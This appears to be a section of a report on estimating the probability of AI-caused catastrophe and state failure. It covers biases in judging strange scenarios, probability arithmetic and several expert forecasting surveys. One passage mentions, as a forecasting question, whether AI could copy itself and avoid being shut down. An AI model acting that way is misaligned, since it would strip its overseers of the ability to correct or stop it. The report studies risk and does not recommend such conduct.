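Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985). Students read about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about vague or internal ones, such as disorientation and an inflamed liver. Some only read the description, while others also tried to imagine catching the disease. Imagining the easy symptoms made students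 think they were more likely to catch it, while trying to imagine the difficult ones made them think it was less likely.

This is the best evidence for the claim that people underrate what they can't picture. But it poses a small problem for writers like Karnofsky, because asking sceptical readers to picture something strange may convince them less than a dry description would.

The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, but the evidence for this has been questioned. In related studies, people who struggled to list eight habits that raised their risk of heart disease sometimes concluded that their risk was low. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, could account for 200 significant findings about such effects.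 The only registered replication, in which researchers commit to a plan before collecting data, also failed to support the effects. These doubts rest on one critic's analysis and one new study, and neither repeated the disease experiment.

An older result has held up better. In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman found that people wrongly thought certain letters were more common at the start of English words than in third place, apparently because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. A 2016 replication with about 2,900 participants found the same error, though judging how common letters are is quite different from judging the future.

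Adding detail can make an event seem more likely than it is. In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. An invasion plus a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason, but the average estimate for the combination was more than three times as high. The table includes a similar question that Tversky and Kahneman put to 245 students.

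| Event in 1983 | Who answered | Event alone | With a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superpowers suspend relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% (after an invasion of Poland) |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% (with a dramatic price rise) |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% (after a Californian earthquake) |

*Burdensome Details*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that futurists' long histories of the future can become more convincing with each added detail, even though each detail makes the whole story less likely. Hammond's timetable for the United States is open to this criticism.

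But the experiment doesn't show which estimate was wrong. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The people who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a crisis that the others hadn't imagined, in which case 0.47 per cent was the better estimate.

Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated a related test with 1,032 people, using descriptions of two fictional people instead of forecasts. Participants overrated the more detailed statement about one of them, Linda, but probably not about the other, James. The bias seems real but seems to depend on the story.

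Listing the ways something could happen also tends to raise estimates of its probability, as Tversky and Derek Koehler found in *Support Theory* (1994). In one study, students put the chance that a random American death had a natural cause at 58 per cent on average. Their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 per cent, and the true figure was about 92 per cent. For unnatural causes, listing them raised the total from 32 to 53 per cent, when the true figure was about 8 per cent. A list can correct an estimate that is too low or inflate one that is too high. Listing the alternatives instead lowers the estimate.

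Even this rule has exceptions. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that people's estimates for the parts sometimes added up to less than their estimate for the whole. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that listing unusual examples could lower an estimate, so a list of bizarre AI disasters might make the whole category seem less likely. Together, the experiments give no reason to adjust every estimate for a strange scenario in the same direction.

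### One story or many routes

Multiplication gives a better idea of what the estimates should be. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening once the previous steps have happened. Every step sounds likely, but the whole story probably won't happen:

**0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, or about 11 per cent**

If each step has a 59 per cent chance, the whole story has a chance of only 0.5 per cent. But suppose there are twenty such stories, each with a 0.5 per cent chance and none affecting the others. The chance that at least one happens is:

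**1 − 0.995²⁰ = 0.095, or about 9.5 per cent**

So each story could have odds of 200 to 1 against it, and there would still be almost a one in ten chance that one of them comes true. Similarly, Hammond's country of company towns can be very unlikely even if some form of state failure is much more likely. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge risks by telling stories tend to think an outcome reached by a series of likely steps is more probable than an equally probable one with many possible causes, each unlikely.

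The total for many routes depends heavily on the inputs, all of them invented here.

| Case | Chance that at least one story happens |
|---|---|
| Twenty independent stories at 0.5% each | 9.5% |
| Twenty independent stories at 0.05% each | 1% |
| Twenty stories that all need a condition with a 5% chance, and have a 10% chance each if it holds | 4.4% |

Nobody has measured the chance of any single scenario, and people may write down 0.5 per cent because it feels like almost nothing. Twenty such guesses then produce an alarming total, mostly because the list is long. In the last row, each scenario still has a 0.5 per cent chance overall, but they all depend on a shared condition, so they tend to happen or fail together. Several AI scenarios, for example, lead to state failure only if soldiers and police stop obeying the government. Good evidence that they would keep obeying would make all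 of those scenarios less likely.

Dividing an event into steps can also make it look too unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50 per cent chance at each, and got roughly 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. His win alone doesn't prove that the estimate was bad, but the later stages deserved more than 50 per cent, because a candidate who has survived three stages has probably shown strengths that will help with the rest. Similarly, a government that has already lost its revenue and its allies is more likely to lose control of its army than one that still has them.

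### Failures of imagination and failed prophecies

People who think unfamiliarity is no evidence against a danger often cite the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. A group too small to fill a platoon carried out the attacks with resources that were trivial by a government's standards. Before then, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and in the late 1990s the United States put far more effort into containing Serbia than into countering al-Qaeda.

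But officials had imagined much of what happened on 9/11. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight* describes a July 1995 intelligence estimate that predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation as vulnerable. The Federal Aviation Administration had considered suicide hijackings. The government's main mistake was to rank the threat by the number of people it had already killed. This supports Suleyman's complaint that people acknowledge a warning and then do nothing more than it supports the idea that they couldn't picture the danger. The example was also chosen with hindsight, since analysts imagine many attacks that never happen and no commission investigates those.

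Sceptics can point to many predicted collapses that didn't happen. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed many people in that decade, but far fewer than he predicted, and India roughly doubled its wheat harvest between 1965 and 1972. Before 2000, some commentators expected a fault in how computers stored dates to shut down banks and power stations, but the new year brought only minor problems. The warnings may have prevented some of the harm, because organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, but countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems.

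Some of these prophets were partly right. In an essay published in 1970, the dissident Andrei Amalrik asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. He expected a long war with China to bring it down and its republics to break away. The war never came, but the Soviet Union did break up into its republics in 1991. Anyone who rejected his essay because they correctly doubted there would be a war with China would still have been wrong about the breakup.

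Predictions of collapse have a poor record, so a confident one provides little information, and a reader who hears one should stay close to the base rate but has no reason to go below it. The strangeness of the outcome doesn't justify a lower estimate either. People in rich democracies find state failure hard to picture largely because it hasn't happened to them, and the base rate already takes that into account.

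The record of past predictions can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. State failure and societal collapse leave plenty of survivors, so people who predict them can't explain any lack of correct predictions in the same way.

### When a missing mechanism counts

If nobody can explain how something would happen, that is some evidence that it can't. How much depends on whether the people looking for a mechanism would have found one if it existed. Let *p* be the estimate before the search, and *m* the chance that the searchers would find nothing even if there were a mechanism. If they find nothing, then:

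**new estimate = (*p* × *m*) ÷ (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*)**

The table starts from an estimate of 10 per cent and uses invented values for *m*.

| Who looked and found nothing | *m* | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A casual reader, for an hour | 99% | 9.9% |
| A few experts, on a difficult problem | 60% | 6% |
| Many experts, for years, in a field they understand well | 10% | 1% |

One person's failure to picture a scenario is therefore almost no evidence against it, but a long and competent search that finds no mechanism is strong evidence. Admiral Leahy's certainty that the atomic bomb would fail belongs near the top of the table, because nothing he knew about ordinary explosives would have led him to nuclear fission. Some proponents argue that an AI much cleverer than people would find methods nobody can foresee. If so, *m* is close to 100 per cent and the missing mechanism hardly counts against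 their scenario, but it doesn't support the scenario either, so they need other evidence for their estimate.

The kind of step missing from a scenario also matters. People who study weapons have good reason not to publish a working method, so the lack of a public method for making a pathogen is weak evidence that none exists. Explaining why soldiers would stop obeying their government doesn't help terrorists, and researchers have decades of coups and failed states to learn from. If a scenario describes the weapon but not how the government loses its army, that is a reason to lower the estimated probability of state failure, though not necessarily of mass death.

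### Checks for a strange scenario

1. Find out what makes it hard to picture. If the outcome is merely unfamiliar, or unpleasant to think about, that should count for almost nothing. A step that nobody can explain after a serious search should count for more.

2. Estimate the general outcome before the detailed story, and make sure the story gets the lower number. It helps to think in numbers of cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave the narrower group the higher figure. When the question was about 100 men, 25 per cent made this mistake, and only 11 per cent did if they also estimated how many of the men were over 55. For state failure, one could ask how many of 100 similar countries would lose the ability to collect taxes within twenty years, and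 in how many of those AI would be the main cause.

3. Describe the safeguards in as much detail as the threat. Five paragraphs on a cyberattack and one line saying that the authorities would respond will tilt most readers towards collapse. The safeguards might include manual switches, paper records, foreign loans and neighbouring police forces. The reverse mistake is to list every safeguard without asking whether they all depend on the same phone network.

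4. Look for conditions that several routes share, and examine those before adding more routes to the list.

5. Decide in advance what would change the estimate. For an AI-assisted epidemic, it could be another laboratory trial with newer models. The forecasters who saw the first trial's results did this when they said how far a better result for novices with AI would raise their estimates.

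## What forecasters estimate, and what their questions leave out

The forecasts of a human-caused epidemic covered one kind of disaster, but other surveys have covered AI disasters in general. Their headline estimates range from under 0.1 per cent to 70 per cent, mostly because the questions define disaster differently, and partly because different people answered them. None of the main surveys includes a direct question about how likely a government is to lose control of its country.

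### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For scale, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Those experts were computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks, so the panel is broader than the small field that studies AI disasters professionally.

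In the ninth wave, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer expected a transport accident or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

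The threshold of 50 deaths is much easier to reach than the threshold of $100 billion in damage. A single train crash can kill 50 people, while the NotPetya cyberattack did about $10 billion in damage. Hurricane Katrina passed both thresholds and the American government continued to function, so the 62 per cent estimate is weak evidence about whether states will survive.

Experts and superforecasters also thought that, if such an event happens, it has a one in four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035. For the experts, that works out at roughly 16 per cent by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25) and 31 per cent by 2035.

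The estimates are much lower for larger events. The panel also considered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, which today is over 800 million people, within five years. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, those figures rise to 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

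Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because it would give governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

Neither set of figures is a forecast of what will happen, because each assumes a particular speed of progress. If those were the only two possibilities, then:

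**overall risk = chance of rapid progress × risk if rapid + chance of slow progress × risk if slow**

For illustration, if the chance of rapid progress were one in four, the risk by 2100 would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates how fast AI will improve. In the previous wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. This is only one benchmark, and being good at software is far from matching the best humans at everything.

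In the same wave, superforecasters and experts expected more disasters from AI than the public did, but they were also more optimistic about its overall effect. About 70 per cent of superforecasters and 58 per cent of experts thought AI's effect on the United States over twenty years would be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42 per cent of the public.

### Dictatorship, fraud and government action

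Three other questions in the ninth wave were closer to politics. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight include the United States, India, Germany and Japan. The median expert expects the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay about the same until 2040. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that two more will be classed as authoritarian, and a 5 per cent chance that three more will.

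This would be a change of regime. The forecasters who expected it wrote about surveillance, censorship and repression, which all need a government that can get its orders carried out. Adding the 25 per cent to an estimate of state failure would be a mistake, because these experts were mostly worried about states that are too strong.

Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Even the higher forecast implies growth of about 22 per cent a year, compared with about 27 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025. Losses of $70 billion would be only about 0.2 per cent of American output. Many respondents thought deepfakes and personalised messages would cause much of the increase, so the forecast is largely about fraud, which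 can cause large financial losses without disrupting a country's electricity supply or police.

The panel also gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. Someone who read only the headline forecast could easily think it had come true.

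### A one in ten chance of catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contains the most alarming recent figures. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

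The experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies take no new measures. The highest estimates were 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming practical, cost-effective measures are taken, both fell to about 12 per cent, but none of the 24 estimates fell below 5 per cent.

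The University of Queensland (2026) announced the results with a statement by Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, that experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Many people would probably take "catastrophic" to mean something like the end of civilisation. In the study, it could mean any of the following:

- more than a million deaths
- more than $100 billion in financial losses
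- a collapse of democracy around the world, or a dictatorship that nobody can remove
- a total surveillance state
- a breakdown of society, with civil wars as an example
- a collapse of infrastructure across a continent, with several countries losing power as an example

The Iberian blackout of April 2025 fits the last example, but it endangered neither the Spanish nor the Portuguese government. Saeri and colleagues accept that their examples aren't equally bad, and suggest that a permanent dictatorship might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. They also say that some experts may have thought mostly about the harms that were easiest to quantify, such as financial losses.

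The 18 probabilities can't be added because the categories overlap, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. But one attack with an AI-designed germ could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between AI companies could be its underlying cause. If all the categories covered the same few events, the chance of at least one catastrophe might be little more than the largest single figure, 21.5 per cent.

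### Why the two panels look so far apart

One panel estimates a 21.5 per cent chance that a single category of AI risk will cause a catastrophe by 2030. The other estimates a 0.08 to 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by then, which makes the first estimate about 20 to 270 times as high.

Most of this difference comes from how the event is defined. LEAP's experts gave about a 16 per cent chance by 2031 to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is 16 to 200 times the probability they gave the larger event over roughly the same period. The Delphi study uses the same financial threshold. The comparison is still rough, because LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths is much lower than the Delphi study's million, while the Delphi study also counts surveillance and dictatorship.

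In 2024, members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, considered deaths from AI separately from other harms. Their combined estimate was about a 10 per cent chance that, within ten years, AI would directly cause more than a million deaths in a single year, or about 5 per cent over five years if the risk is spread evenly. That is well below the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities, but far above the 0.08 to 1 per cent that LEAP's experts gave for the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2030.

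Samotsvety's forecasts also show how much depends on the method of averaging. Six people gave 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 per cent.

| Way of combining the six forecasts | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds (Samotsvety's method) | 9.7% |
| Median | 13% |
| Ordinary mean | 17.3% |

The Delphi figures are means, while LEAP's are medians. A few very high estimates can raise a mean more than a median. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, so the Delphi medians would probably have been lower.

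The choice of experts probably raised the Delphi figures too. The participants specialise in AI risk, and some volunteered through a public form. Of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Each person rated only the risks in their own areas, and Saeri and colleagues think they may have been especially worried about those. As few as 34 people rated some risks. Measuring this effect exactly would require asking both panels the same question. An older tournament did ask specialists and generalists the same questions, and its results give some idea of how much the two groups can differ.

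### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or other risks and the others superforecasters. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments, and could earn money by persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. As in LEAP, a catastrophe meant the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity.

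The experts' estimate of catastrophe was about twice as high as the superforecasters'. The two groups differed most on AI, where the experts put the chance of extinction at about 3 per cent, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. If a similar difference applied to the Delphi panel, it would matter, but much less than the definition of catastrophe does.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Some participants blamed the format. They debated in written comments, replies could take more than a week, and a single question could take an hour and a half to research. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism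 movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

In a survey of the public run alongside the tournament, people's estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they asked for percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a thousandth of that effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates.

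In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up study on AI alone, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over eight weeks, they read, wrote and talked on video calls. The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried experts spent a median of 31.

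| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Many participants said the arguments weren't the reason for the changes they did make. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so they didn't simply misunderstand each other.

The worried group and the sceptics both saw about a 90 per cent chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work. They disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human ability in every field, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

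The two groups gave similar forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group saw a 40 per cent chance. Many sceptics therefore think the danger is real but will take a long time to develop.

The two groups disagreed because they counted different things as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and might bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about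 5 per cent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes the next few years will settle the argument. It comes from just 22 people, whom the institute picked because they disagreed, so the 20 per cent isn't an estimate of what AI experts in general believe.

### How the forecasts have done so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

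| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On all 38 questions together, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the results don't show that the experts were right about extinction. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups were much more accurate than the public, but no more accurate than a formula that continued the existing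 trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate than a typical individual's.

People who did well on the short-run questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than people who did badly, so we can't use short-run accuracy to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to trust. The surprises about AI are a good reason to give more weight to the possibility of rapid progress, but they don't show how dangerous it would be.

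### The missing question

The table lists the main figures. Each row is about harm from AI unless it lists another cause. The Delphi figures assume no new safety measures. "10% die" means more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Event | By | Group and year | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 62% |
| The same | 2050 | LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 70% |
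| The same | 2050 | Public, 2026 | 35% |
| 10% die, slow AI progress | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| 10% die, rapid AI progress | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| 10% die from any cause, rapid AI progress | 2100 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 15% |
| Two more large democracies become authoritarian, rapid AI progress | 2040 | LEAP experts, 2026 | About 25% |
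| At least $93 billion in cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, rapid AI progress | 2031 | LEAP experts, 2026 | 25% |
| Catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Delphi experts, 2025 | 21.5% |
| Catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks | 2030 | Delphi experts, 2025 | 21% |
| Catastrophic harm from centralised power | 2030 | Delphi experts, 2025 | 18% |
| Over a million deaths in one year | 2034 | Samotsvety, 2024 | 10% |
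| US civil war with over a million deaths in one year, any cause | 2034 | Samotsvety, 2024 | 0.92% |
| 10% die from any cause | 2100 | Tournament experts / superforecasters, 2022 | 20% / 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 2100 | Tournament experts / superforecasters, 2022 | 6% / 1% |
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | Worried / sceptical group, 2023 | 20% / 0.12% |
| Extinction, major population loss or very low well-being | Next 1,000 years | Worried / sceptical group, 2023 | 40% / 30% |

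No row in the table covers state failure. One of the 24 Delphi risks is "governance failure", but the researchers defined it as regulation that fails to keep up with AI. A state could regulate AI badly and still perform its other functions, such as collecting taxes. The study's examples of catastrophe include civil war and the breakdown of society, but an expert's single percentage covers all the examples, including financial losses.

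Samotsvety's forecast of an American civil war comes closest to this report's subject, but it covers war from any cause and requires a million deaths in a year. One forecaster started from a base rate of about 3 per cent for a civil war within ten years, then lowered it to 0.5 per cent because a million deaths is such a high threshold. Samotsvety also listed "widespread civil disorder" among the subjects its members wanted to forecast but didn't get to.

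Past events show what these limits would miss. Suppose that AI caused something similar to each event in the next table.

| Event | 50 deaths or $100 billion? | A million deaths in a year? | A tenth of humanity? | Did a state fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A train crash that kills 60 people | Yes | No | No | No |
| COVID-19, 2020–21 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Somalia, 1991–92 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
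| The Soviet Union, 1991 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Both state failures would count only under a limit so low that a train crash also meets it. A Samotsvety forecaster mentions an estimate of 3 million excess deaths in Russia in the ten years after the Soviet collapse. That averages 300,000 a year, well below the group's threshold.

The LEAP figures set very loose limits on the probability that experts should give to AI causing at least one state failure by 2050. Almost any such failure would kill at least 50 people, so the probability shouldn't be above 62 per cent. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would almost certainly bring down at least one government, so the probability shouldn't be below 1 per cent with slow progress or 5 per cent with rapid progress. These lower limits don't apply to any particular country.

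Political scientists such as Goldstone and colleagues have forecast instability, but their model has no variable for AI. Forecasters might do better to estimate the chance that by 2040 at least one country of more than 10 million people loses control of its capital for six months, or collects less than half its usual tax revenue for two years running, with AI as a main cause. Greece and Peru would not have met this test in their worst recent years. The hardest part would be agreeing on the cause, since even AI's role in the attack on Britain's benefits department is still unclear.

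### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on figures like these. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI would cause a catastrophe. The third is personal judgement, which nobody can test for events that almost never happen. If nothing happens, forecasts of 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent both look right.

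Much of the evidence above supports them. The public's answers changed by a factor of a million depending on how the question was worded, months of discussion didn't bring the groups together, and forecasters' short-run accuracy didn't show whose long-run forecasts to trust. Institutions also present the figures with more authority than they deserve. MIT's web page *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that 18 areas of risk "carry" at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe, as though someone had measured it. Saeri and colleagues say in a footnote that the numbers summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies. Yet they also compare the numbers with safety standards under which a 10 per cent risk over five years would be intolerable. Industries such as aviation can check their estimates against long accident records, but there is no such record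 for AI catastrophes.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities are useful even for rare and unique events, because they let others track who turns out to be right and governments can use them alongside scenarios and other methods. Hickman isn't neutral, since she worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and co-authored the tournament and the 22-person study. But the accuracy check supports her point about tracking who is right. Because the superforecasters wrote down 2.3 per cent and not just "unlikely", others can now see that they underestimated AI.

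Narayanan and Kapoor also say that policies to restrict AI are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the essay on their blog, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. A government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate of the risk, even if it never writes one down.

The disagreement matters less for some decisions than for others. A measure is worth its cost if:

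**probability of catastrophe > cost ÷ (share of the risk it removes × loss from the catastrophe)**

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs $10 billion, it is worth doing when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1 per cent. Both groups in the 2023 study should then support it, although the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent is only just high enough. If it costs $1 trillion, the probability has to be above 10 per cent, and only the worried group should support it. Governments can therefore pay for disease surveillance or better backups without settling the argument about probability, but they would have to address it when deciding whether to stop AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

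Their objection is also weaker for state failure than for extinction. States have failed many times, so a forecaster can start from a measured rate and adjust it for the expected effect of AI. The adjustment would still depend on judgement, but other people could check the starting rate, and they wouldn't have to wait until 2100 to see whether the forecast was accurate.
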